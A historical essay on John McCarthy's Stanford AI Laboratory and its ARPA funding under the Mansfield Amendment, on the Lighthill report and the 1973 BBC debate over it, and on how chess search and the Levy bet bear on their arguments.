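# John McCarthy, the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Lighthill debate of 1973

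## The Stanford laboratory, its military sponsor and the Mansfield Amendment, 1962 to 1972

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. He named the field in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and a few years later designed Lisp, which became the standard programming language of AI research. From 1963 to 1980 he headed what became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) in California. In 1973 he was one of three scientists who answered Sir James Lighthill on BBC television. Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, had written a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council and thought the general-purpose robot was a mirage. In the same years SAIL's main sponsor, the US Defense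 Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, at times called DARPA), wanted military results from research it had long funded with few questions.

### From MIT to the Stanford foothills

McCarthy came to Stanford because he had lost patience with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had been pressing MIT to adopt timesharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, but the administration stalled by asking for a study of demand. He told the historian William Aspray in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) that this was like asking ditchdiggers whether anyone needed steam shovels. When George Forsythe of Stanford telephoned with an offer, McCarthy tried to put him off by insisting on a full professorship. He recalled to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson in *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that Forsythe got him one. McCarthy moved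 in the autumn of 1962. The Digital Equipment Corporation gave him the most basic version of the PDP-1, a small computer.

McCarthy went for money to ARPA, which had just set up an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to fund computing research. Its first head was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist whom McCarthy knew from the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. Licklider had wanted McCarthy to run a timesharing project at MIT and was disappointed that he had left. He also worried that the two had been too close at the firm. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider never did, but he eventually gave McCarthy a small contract. It supported six people from 15 June 1963, according to *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973), a tenth-anniversary report edited by the laboratory's administrator, Lester Earnest.

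The PDP-1 soon proved too small. After Ivan Sutherland succeeded Licklider, McCarthy applied for a much larger contract, chiefly to buy a PDP-6, which cost about as much as employing one person for 30 years. He wanted a big memory for Lisp programs that would reason in mathematical logic. He also wanted to build robots, for a theoretical reason he summed up in the slogan "Description, not mere discrimination." Most work on computer vision at the time sorted pictures into classes, such as letters of the alphabet, but a robot that has to pick up an object also needs a description of where the object is and how its parts fit together.

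McCarthy badly underestimated how long his robotics work would take. In his first robotics proposal, he planned to have a machine assemble a Heathkit, a home electronics kit that required a lot of wiring and soldering, within a couple of years. He told Aspray in 1989 that still nobody had managed the soldering.

The PDP-6 arrived in June 1966. The project had outgrown its campus rooms, and that summer it moved to the D.C. Power Laboratory, a building in the foothills about five miles away. A telephone company had almost finished the building as a research centre, then changed its mind and passed it to Stanford, which did not know what to do with it. McCarthy had set up his laboratory informally, by announcing that it existed and appointing himself director. He had little to do with the rest of his department.

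### What the laboratory did with the money

By early 1968 just over 100 people worked on the project, and ARPA paid about half of them. Earnest counted 128 people in June 1973, and ARPA paid about two-thirds of them at least in part. The laboratory spent $9.2 million of ARPA money over the ten years. Pay and benefits took 43% of this, computers and related equipment 26%, the university's indirect costs 23% and other running expenses 8%. The average is about $920,000 a year, but the project began with six people, so it must have spent far less than that at the start and a good deal more by the end.

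The best demonstration of the laboratory's robotics was the assembly of an automobile water pump by a mechanical arm. A camera located the pump's base on a pallet, and the arm moved the base against a set of stops, slid guide pins into the screw holes and laid a gasket over them. The program checked the gasket by camera and found the cover by touch. Then the arm picked up a power screwdriver, drove in six screws and tested that the pump turned freely. This was real assembly with visual, touch and force feedback, though the tools lay in fixed places and a feeder supplied the screws. Earnest admitted that the demonstration's vision programs were special-purpose and "have no general interest". Other groups had copied the arm, and the task language could be adapted to other manipulators.

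Much of the laboratory's work did not involve robots. One group had a program that translated short English paragraphs into French by working from meaning rather than grammar. Raj Reddy had taken his system for recognising continuous speech with him to Carnegie Mellon University. McCarthy himself worked on formal reasoning, which expresses knowledge and proofs in a logic that a computer can handle. The practical aim was to replace debugging with computer-checked proofs that a program met its specification. By 1973 the laboratory had working proof-checkers of this kind.

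The laboratory also hosted musicians, who used the computer at night and discovered an efficient way to synthesise instrumental sounds, though McCarthy insisted to Nilsson that no ARPA money went into music. The National Institutes of Health paid for a psychiatrist's simulation of a paranoid patient, and NASA paid for software that compared photographs of Mars.

### Funding with few questions

McCarthy asked only ARPA for AI money. He told Aspray that he would send in a rather detailed proposal and get back a contract with a very short statement of work. ARPA never granted the full amount, but it never told him what to leave out, and nobody criticised how he used the money. He did not think he had abused this freedom, because everything he supported, he said, was somewhere in the proposals. When he asked Sutherland for permission to hire an executive officer, a job that went to Earnest, Sutherland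 agreed that he needed one because he was the only ARPA contractor who had never submitted a quarterly progress report.

Edward Feigenbaum, who came to Stanford in 1965, remembered even less formality. His project, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It began in McCarthy's laboratory and got its own ARPA budget in 1970. He told Aspray, in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), that his proposals to ARPA were "little more than a handshake", and that nobody objected if he changed his mind halfway through a year about which problem was most interesting. A typical grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, was then perhaps $25,000 or $35,000, too little to build a large experimental system. Feigenbaum conceded that to people outside ARPA's circle, the arrangement looked like patronage for the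 students and friends of a few leading figures.

The office's military argument, as Licklider put it in 1964, was that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and direct forces. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, describes his research categories as so broad that McCarthy and his peers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. The researchers seldom had to make the military case for AI themselves.

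### Section 203

In November 1969, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1970. Section 203 barred the Pentagon from using the act's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The section became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

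The Mansfield Amendment passed during the Vietnam War, when many Americans had come to distrust what they called the military-industrial complex and its hold on university science. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (February 1970) reported Mansfield's argument that universities depended too much on military money. Under the budget request for fiscal 1970, the Pentagon would spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, against $277 million for the NSF. Mansfield wanted the military share cut to a quarter of the NSF's by the end of the following fiscal year. He said that if civilian agencies did not make up the difference, the smaller total "would not be a national calamity". He was mainly trying to reduce universities' dependence on the military, and pushing military research towards quicker results was at most a side effect, although it turned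 out to be the effect that mattered for AI researchers.

The Pentagon first responded that it already funded only relevant research and expected no new kind of review. This angered Mansfield. On 2 December David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered project managers to write a plain statement of each project's military purpose and to end any project that had none. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, still defended military support for basic science, and named computer science among the fields the Pentagon needed. He argued that the NSF would be an ineffective middleman if it took over, because its staff would not know the military's problems well enough to spot a useful result.

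Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, to find out what the Pentagon had done. Its findings of June 1970, in GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, look like this:

| Organisation | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
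| Army | 1,579 | 64 | about $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | about $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | about $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | none |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | none |

The military services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Only 220 of the 434 held any fiscal 1970 money, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research. About $6.6 million of that was for work the services had already funded or were doing in their own laboratories, so they cancelled plans for only $2.2 million. But GAO pointed out that most projects ran for years on annual instalments, so one year's figure left out much of what researchers would lose later.

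Nobody had defined the Mansfield Amendment's test, and the Pentagon issued no common criteria for applying it. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass if described in the proper phrases. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Army's field office in Durham rejected 28 currently funded projects, and headquarters restored half of them.

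Of the organisations whose procedures the auditors examined, ARPA interpreted the law most leniently. It required each project to have at least one potential military application, which the project managers, programme directors and sometimes the contractors described in a jointly written statement. ARPA's director gave the House Armed Services Committee another reason why no project had failed the test. He and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, soon after taking over, and had tried to turn each one strongly towards defence. By his account, this change of direction preceded Section 203, which added a written record of relevance for every project. The auditors were not entirely convinced. They sampled ARPA's behavioural science and questioned, for instance, a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for social scientists, which they thought was more appropriate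 for the NSF. They did not examine SAIL.

The Pentagon was already cutting its basic and applied research by 13 to 15% that year for other reasons. An Air Force official explained in Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, in July 1970, that the budget cuts far exceeded the value of any work that was doubtful under the amendment, and that the Air Force had used Section 203 mainly to choose what to cut. A scientist who lost a grant in 1970 could easily have blamed Mansfield for a cut that was coming anyway.

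The strict wording lasted for one fiscal year. The House voted in May 1970 to drop it, after its Armed Services Committee had warned of harm to research that the military would need in five to ten years. The compromise, Section 204 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970), became law on 7 October. It removed the words "direct and apparent" and "specific", and required only that a project have, in the secretary of defence's opinion, "a potential relationship" to a military function or operation. In the next section of the act, Congress expressed the view that basic research needed more government funding and that a larger share of that funding should come through the NSF. In the 1990s, amendments to the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* (2019) loosened the test further, requiring only "potential interest" to the Defense Department.

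### Relevance statements, a budget line and the trouble over robots

AI researchers remembered the Mansfield Amendment as a turning point, even though it lasted only a year and ARPA's AI programme lost no projects to it, partly because of the paperwork it brought. In January 1970 ARPA's director ordered that every request for a new or extended project include a section on its military relevance. The researchers tried to write these sections but did it badly. Feigenbaum told Aspray that what they knew about the military would have fitted in a thimble. ARPA's staff gave up on their drafts and wrote the sections themselves, and Stanford never saw them. Students later obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with military projects attributed to him that he had never heard of. In 1989, with two decades of later bureaucracy to compare it with, Feigenbaum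 called the amendment "the end of Eden" but also, almost in the same breath, "only one tiny little nail", the first of very many.

The other part of the answer is a change inside IPTO. Lawrence Roberts, who became its director in 1969, turned AI from a loose part of larger computing efforts into a formal programme with subprogrammes and its own budget line, which the Pentagon and Congress could more easily find and question. The National Research Council says this change, reinforced by the Mansfield Amendment, led to a growing demand for interim reports and tangible results, but that funding for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not diminish much. Roberts was willing to spend heavily where he could set a target. In 1971 he committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding. His advisers proposed the measurable goal of a system that could follow a limited number of speakers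 in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

ARPA's next director, Stephen Lukasik, asked around 1970 or 1971 what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and Steve Crocker, an ARPA programme manager, assembled a thick document in reply. Feigenbaum believed they had won the argument because of DENDRAL, a project he ran that solved problems at the level of expert chemists, though he granted that this was a Stanford view of events. He recalled that in about 1972 Lukasik drew the curve of a normal project for ARPA's leading researchers, falling to zero after five years. Lukasik then drew a horizontal line and said that this was AI, his long-term investment. George Heilmeier's much harsher redirection of the agency came later.

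McCarthy remembered these years less cheerfully. He told Aspray that from about 1970 ARPA became "increasingly short range" and wanted to know what researchers would do for it in the next two years. He said it abolished robotics, or at least claimed to, because robots were for factory production and ARPA wanted "things that go bang". It occasionally cut an item from a proposal and reduced the funding. But McCarthy also thought that ARPA's doctrines changed more than the work it paid for, and his own laboratory's history supports this. The laboratory kept its robots, and Earnest described a major effort in 1973 on robotics for industrial automation, the kind of work ARPA had supposedly given up. McCarthy could no longer remember whether another sponsor had helped, and he admitted that he had ignored such matters as far as he could.

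The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in nearby Menlo Park, had a harder time. Its AI centre, founded in 1966 under Charles Rosen, had proposed to develop automatons that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment, and had committed itself to pursuing this aim through a mobile robot called Shakey. Shakey produced lasting research, including STRIPS, a program that worked out sequences of actions to reach a goal. But according to the National Research Council, the sponsor's expectations changed, which exposed the programme to substantial criticism despite these results. McCarthy, who was not part of SRI, thought that Shakey and STRIPS had been a good start before they "were clobbered", and he referred Aspray to Nilsson, who had experienced SRI's troubles first-hand.

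SRI was probably more exposed because it had committed so much to one robot. At SAIL, robotics was one of many activities under a broad contract, and McCarthy could continue it within whatever total budget ARPA allowed. ARPA still supported some AI work at SRI, which Roberts chose in 1971 as one of the main groups for his speech programme.

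## Lighthill's report and the BBC debate, 1972 to 1973

In September 1971, Brian Flowers, a physicist who chaired the Science Research Council (SRC), asked Sir James Lighthill to assess the state of AI. The SRC was the main funder of British university science. According to *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, Flowers wanted "a considered appreciation" of the field to help the SRC make policy. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He was famous for his work on fluids and had never worked on AI.

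### Why the SRC wanted an outsider

The SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research, some of which would be expensive to fund. The two main British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted American computers, and Bushell (2025) suggests in *Brain boxes* that the cost worried the SRC.

The senior scientists at Edinburgh had also fallen out. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, became director of the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined him from Cambridge a year later. Longuet-Higgins saw AI as a tool for understanding the brain and had little interest in it for its own sake. Gregory did much of the department's routine administration until he left for Bristol in 1970. His colleagues, who were already competing for computer time,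 then argued over who should take over the administration. The university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and made each research group a department. But the school's main sponsor had heard about the discord, according to the University of Edinburgh's history of the subject.

Michie never accepted that the report had any proper standing. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) pointed out that Flowers had commissioned it personally without referring it to the SRC's governing council. The council had already endorsed a review by its own computing committee, published in June 1972, that named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics deserving more support. Lighthill confirmed in his introduction that the chairman had commissioned him. His claim that the report was independent is harder to accept, because Agar (2020), in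 *What is science for?*, a study based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, found that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer.

Lighthill promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading, conversation and correspondence. He worked 39 full days and charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He named about 50 people, including McCarthy, whose writings or comments had helped him, but Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without ever asking for their views. Lighthill wrote to A.H. Cook, a professor about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects Cook briefed him frankly.

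Lighthill also visited Edinburgh, where Michie's group was building a robot called Freddy. In 1973 Michie implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work, but in 1990 Michie recalled that Lighthill had asked to see Freddy without wanting anyone to run it or explain it. The details are therefore doubtful, though on either account Lighthill learned little about the robot. The published report does not include Lighthill's opinion of Edinburgh, because he removed every specific comment on British research before it appeared.

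### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI work into three categories by its long-term purpose. The full report and the replies to it are online in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*.

Category A was advanced automation, or getting machines to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models of, say, visual memory and compared them with what psychologists and neurobiologists had observed. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, but that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling to biology, than they were to each other. If AI consisted only of these two categories, he saw no reason to fund them as one field.

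The argument therefore depended on category B, in which B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean an automatic device that mimics human abilities without replacing people in any useful job. He included programs with no body, such as those that played games or moved imaginary blocks around a table. As he understood it, researchers usually defended such work by saying that it would produce general techniques for automation and help scientists explain the human abilities it copied.

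He judged the work by this defence. If robot building is worthwhile only for what it contributes to automation and brain science, and it has contributed little to them after 25 years, then the case for it fails, and so does the case for AI as a single field.

Lighthill's evidence consisted mostly of disappointing results. Robots with cameras and arms needed a lot of computer time to tell everyday objects apart, even when the objects had very different shapes and the background was fairly plain. General problem-solving programs did badly on real problems, which he blamed largely on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the possibilities a program must examine as it looks further ahead. Programs succeeded when their programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His model of success was DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's chemistry program at Stanford, which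 Lighthill put in category A. He acknowledged that AI research had produced valuable programming languages, some of them through category B.

For his doctorate at MIT, Terry Winograd had written a program that could discuss a table-top of blocks in English, carry out commands and ask about ambiguous ones. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their faith in AI as a unified field. Lighthill admired the thesis and even called the program a robot, but he decided that its main contribution was to the study of human language, which belonged in category C. He doubted that the methods would work for a much larger subject than blocks.

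This way of sorting the work made it very hard for category B to succeed. Lighthill could reassign a good result to automation or to brain science and leave the failures in category B. Michie noticed the same problem in Lighthill's smaller decisions, which put computer chess in category B but robot parcel-packing in category A. The problem also appeared in Lighthill's forecast for the next 25 years, in which he expected practical robots to become part of automation and robots that modelled human thought to become part of psychology, while the rest lost prestige and eventually money.

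Lighthill probably got his scheme from Michie. In a survey for the SRC published in 1965, Michie had drawn the subject as a dumbbell, with advanced computing and automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have based his on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

Agar traces the report to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on the noise made by moving air for 16 months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. It was natural for him to ask which outside problem AI was helping to solve. But he also went beyond this question, speculating that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, though he added that he might be quite wrong.

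### The four replies

Lighthill wanted public disagreement. He thought that scientists funded by military agencies such as ARPA tended to avoid criticizing one another in public to protect the total budget, and that a poorer country like Britain could not afford this. In April 1973 the SRC published his survey with four replies as *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

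Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B should stand for "basic" research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour. He considered this research a science in its own right and a source of ideas and trained people for the other two categories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and thought that AI researchers took credit for programming ideas that others had thought of first, but he warned that ending support for everything called AI would be disastrous. Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for this work. Michie argued that robots were test equipment for a theory of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics.

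Bushell describes Longuet-Higgins as a firm supporter of Lighthill, but Longuet-Higgins also wrote that he sympathised with Sutherland's redefinition. He thought general problems that recur in vision, language and mathematics were worth studying.

Sutherland's reply did the most damage to Lighthill's argument, because if category B has questions of its own, it can be worth funding even if it has never been much use as a bridge. But Sutherland thought much of British AI was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately. He wanted the SRC to support a few capable people for five to seven years and give them a PDP-10, the American computer that ran most of the important AI software. Michie wanted a PDP-10 too, but rejected Sutherland's low opinion of the British work.

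On 16 May Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers, from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, also wrote to Flowers about the report. Charles Rosen of SRI, whose robotics programme had been in difficulty with ARPA, wrote to him on 1 June.

### At the Royal Institution

Lighthill faced his critics on *Controversy*, a BBC series that ran from 1971 to 1975. According to the historian Rupert Cole, each programme had one speaker defend a contentious thesis in the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution in London, before a panel of opponents and an audience that could ask questions. Television rarely showed scientists disagreeing face to face at the time. In a 1972 programme about human evolution, women's liberation activists in the audience heckled the two speakers and walked out during their closing remarks.

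Lighthill's programme was titled *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, after his thesis. He was very pessimistic about using computers, even the largest ones, to give robots anything like human intelligence. The BBC contrasted this with predictions from 20 years earlier that robots would rival or outstrip people by 2000. Michie, Gregory and McCarthy opposed him before an invited audience, with the chemist Sir George Porter in the chair. The thesis was simpler than the report's argument. Lighthill could be right that nobody would build a general-purpose robot for a long time but wrong that basic AI research had no purpose of its own.

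Gregory was on Michie's side, although Lighthill later claimed that the difficulties at Edinburgh had driven Gregory away. Gregory had influenced the robotics that Lighthill thought so unpromising. Michie's group credited him with the maxim that "the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself", and took it as a reason to connect a computer to a camera and an arm, so that it could look things up in its surroundings. Gregory's work on human perception also shaped their ideas about the internal models a robot would need. Category B was therefore drawing on psychology here, as Lighthill said a bridge should.

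The debate was probably recorded in late June 1973. Tate (2017), in *BBC TV*, the Edinburgh web page that accompanies the film, dates it to June, as does Chilton Computing. McCarthy's outline for his speech is in a computer file dated 22 June. Some later accounts give 9 May, and McCarthy could have saved the file again after the debate, but he was more likely still preparing for it. The broadcast date is less certain, but it must be later than the recording date, because the BBC shortened the recording before showing it.

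#### McCarthy's outline

McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, began by defining AI as the study of the mechanisms of intellect, whether or not they have any practical use and however humans or animals realise them. This definition excludes categories A and C and leaves the research that Lighthill wanted to discredit. McCarthy complained that Lighthill had not recognised this view even as something to refute. He was therefore not surprised that Lighthill saw no point in experiments that neither had an application nor modelled a brain.

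The definition also reduced what McCarthy had to prove. He thought it should be enough to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can help answer them, though he added that showing some success would also help. His possible examples of mechanisms were searching a tree of possibilities, telling patterns apart, modelling, induction, learning and being taught. He gave the most detail on how a machine should represent information, whether about a static scene, the laws of motion or somebody's state of mind. He also planned to separate the epistemological part of AI, roughly what a machine needs to know about the world, from the heuristic part, how it uses that knowledge to find an answer. His own work on formal reasoning at Stanford addressed the same concerns, and robots there were only one way of testing ideas.

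McCarthy planned replies to several passages in the report. Lighthill had speculated about the unconscious motives of robot builders, so McCarthy would suggest that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI. Lighthill had also argued that intellect without emotion is no good because it cannot identify the right problems to solve. McCarthy would reply that perhaps humans should keep that decision to themselves for now. To defend research on games, he planned to ask whether Lighthill would have geneticists work on elephants instead of fruit flies, which are much more convenient.

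McCarthy wrote that making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time, and asked why anyone should declare the field a failure after 25 years. This is reasonable, but it would not have helped Flowers decide how much to spend in the meantime. Someone could accept that intellectual mechanisms are a real subject and still doubt that anyone was learning much about them from the current experiments.

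McCarthy partly shared this doubt. Under the heading "Legitimate beefs against AI", he asked whether the public could fairly complain about how researchers had spent its money, and answered that experiments had not contributed enough to theory. He thought too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something no machine had done before. They learned whether their program could do the task, but little else about intelligence. Elsewhere in the outline he called this the field's biggest weakness. The criticism also applied to SAIL's water-pump assembly, which used special-purpose vision programs.

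McCarthy did not think Britain was any worse in this respect. He wrote that the British groups were doing well given their weak computers, although Britain had not yet contributed anything to AI theory comparable to its contribution to calculus. His assessment was kinder than Sutherland's and supported Michie's request for a better computer.

#### The letter to the BBC

McCarthy later watched the edited programme and wrote to the producer, Dominic Flessati, with his opinion of it. The letter is headed 3 January 1973, months before the debate, but the computer file is dated 3 January 1974, so he evidently typed the old year by mistake.

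McCarthy (1974) told Flessati that the editing was fair and that the tape was representative of what the speakers had said. He thought the cuts had mostly improved it, since scientific audiences have limited patience too. Because an unfair cut would have hurt McCarthy, his approval is good evidence that the surviving film is a reliable record of the argument.

McCarthy had one "minor grumble" about the BBC's editing. During the debate, Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics, his own field, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy had replied, in a line that was not in his outline, that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC kept this reply but cut Lighthill's remark, so viewers could not tell that the reply was a dig at Lighthill. McCarthy regretted the cut because mathematicians and physicists, who knew hydrodynamics better than they knew AI, could have used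 Lighthill's pessimism about hydrodynamics to judge his pessimism about AI.

It was a clever point, but the lost remark could also have helped Lighthill. Michie had questioned whether Lighthill could put aside his professional biases, and his belief that his own subject was running out of problems would suggest that he wasn't promoting it at AI's expense. McCarthy also regretted the loss of a scene involving glasses of water, which he had found funny. He supposed the cameras had failed to catch both sides of it.

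### What the SRC and Edinburgh did next

The debate came too late to save the Freddy project, whose funding Michie says ended in February 1973, two months before the SRC published the report. Government departments and agencies were already circulating the report privately. The SRC never formally withdrew the 1972 policy favouring machine intelligence, but according to Michie it hurriedly set that policy aside.

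Edinburgh reorganised again in 1974, creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who had led the university's work on automated reasoning, and a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie (Williams, 2024). Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. Michie wrote that the collapse of funding had forced trained young researchers to go abroad, and that the most gifted tended to go first because they could find jobs most easily.

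Lighthill remembered it differently. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, he claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because it let the university reorganise the subject and move Michie to the sidelines. But in October of that year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who were reviewing British AI, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Their recommendation casts doubt on Lighthill's claim that AI had flourished there in the nine years since his report. His letter is better evidence that he saw the quarrels at Edinburgh as part of the problem he had been asked to solve.

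Many later accounts oversimplify by saying that the report led the British government to end support for AI at most universities. Only Edinburgh and Sussex had major AI groups, so most universities had little to lose. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and he supported automation and brain modelling. Agar mainly investigated why Lighthill wrote what he did and did not set out to trace every grant, but he found that the SRC had steered Lighthill from the start, which makes it hard to treat the report as the sole cause of what followed. Flowers and his colleagues probably had doubts already, and the report gave them a respected scientist's reasons for acting on them.

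The damage was still severe. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade, although some research continued. The next major effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government computing initiative. Its officials called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", and Michie believed they chose the name to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

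## McCarthy's written reply and how the arguments have fared, 1974 to 2026

McCarthy made his case against Lighthill more fully in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974), a six-page review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He mainly objected that Lighthill's three categories leave out AI's own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. He had said much the same in his outline for the debate, but in the review he also gave his reasons for thinking this subject exists.

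McCarthy began with the world that any problem solver faces, in which objects move, actions have partly known effects, and anyone with a goal has only some of the relevant facts. These conditions are the same for animals, people and machines, so he thought the method depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the relevant part of what it knows and split a large problem into smaller ones.

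McCarthy also argued that only experiment shows which methods a class of problems needs. He concluded that researchers should choose problems that test their ideas well, and he thought chess was one. The comparison of chess to fruit flies in his debate outline came from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Kronrod had challenged McCarthy to a match between their countries' chess programs, which the Moscow program won 3–1, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

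Lighthill could have accepted most of this. If problems shape methods, perhaps each class of problems needs its own specialists and there is little to discover in a general science of AI. Roger Needham had identified this as the central issue in his reply to the report, which Chilton Computing reproduces. He wrote that the case for category B was stronger for people who believed in general principles for using heuristics. He knew of one such principle, a theorem about search by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, and doubted that there was much more to find. McCarthy named some abilities that every solver needs, but he did not name a program that had them in a general form.

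### The combinatorial explosion in chess

Lighthill had blamed AI's disappointments largely on the combinatorial explosion. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35. A program that examines each of its own moves and every reply therefore has 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play to judge. After three moves by each side, there are 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion.

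One remedy is to keep only the five most promising moves at each turn, which leaves 5⁶ = 15,625 lines. But the program may discard a good move. If the right move is among the five 95% of the time, independently at each turn, the chance of keeping the right line through all six half-moves is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

A second method, called alpha-beta, saves work without this risk. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries another move and finds that the opponent could reply by taking its queen for nothing. It need not examine the other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. The answer is always the same as that of a full search to the same depth. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it has to judge only 2*W*^(*D*/2) − 1 final positions, where *W* is the number of moves available each turn and *D* is the depth in half-moves,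 assumed even. Marsland notes that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, who analysed the method in 1975, traced the idea to McCarthy's group at MIT.

| Half-moves ahead | Every line | Alpha-beta at its best | Five moves kept each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 25 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 625 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 15,625 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | about 3 million | 390,625 |

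McCarthy complained that Lighthill wrote about the combinatorial explosion as if it were a recent discovery. AI researchers had known about it from the beginning, and they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it, whereas Lighthill used the word for a large store of human knowledge built into a program. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

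The two men used the word differently, and this led them to different views of chess programs. Lighthill thought the heuristics were in the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position at the end of a line. Since people had written the formula, he credited them with the intelligence and the computer only with speed and reliability. McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had also thought the formula mattered most, until experiments showed that choosing which lines to examine mattered more. A program's mistakes usually came from never examining the right line, and less often from misjudging a final position.

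McCarthy was right that chess programs played badly because they missed good lines of play. He hoped programs would choose their lines better, but programmers had them examine every line instead. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) recalled that programmers stopped discarding unpromising moves in about 1969. Their programs played better, because they had sometimes been discarding good moves. Faster computers made examining every line more practical.

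### McCarthy's £250

Lighthill wrote in 1972 that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs and that masters beat them easily. McCarthy replied that if the programs were no better by 1978, he would lose a £250 bet and be disappointed "though not extremely surprised".

McCarthy had made the bet in August 1968, at a party during a conference at Michie's department in Edinburgh. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat him in a friendly game, and McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. According to Levy and Newborn (1982) in *The Levy Bet*, Michie was sitting on the floor nearby and took half the bet. McCarthy and Michie were two of the three men who later opposed Lighthill on television.

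Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The program drew one game and won another, as the Chess Programming Wiki records, so it was no longer the easy opponent Lighthill had described. Levy reported in a newsletter in February 1979 that McCarthy and Michie had paid promptly.

In his review McCarthy also wrote that he thought chess programs lacked the ability to recognise "chess ideas", which he expected master-level play to require. These were general patterns, such as a rook on the seventh rank working with a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). A program would solve the problem in the abstract and then apply the solution to the actual position.

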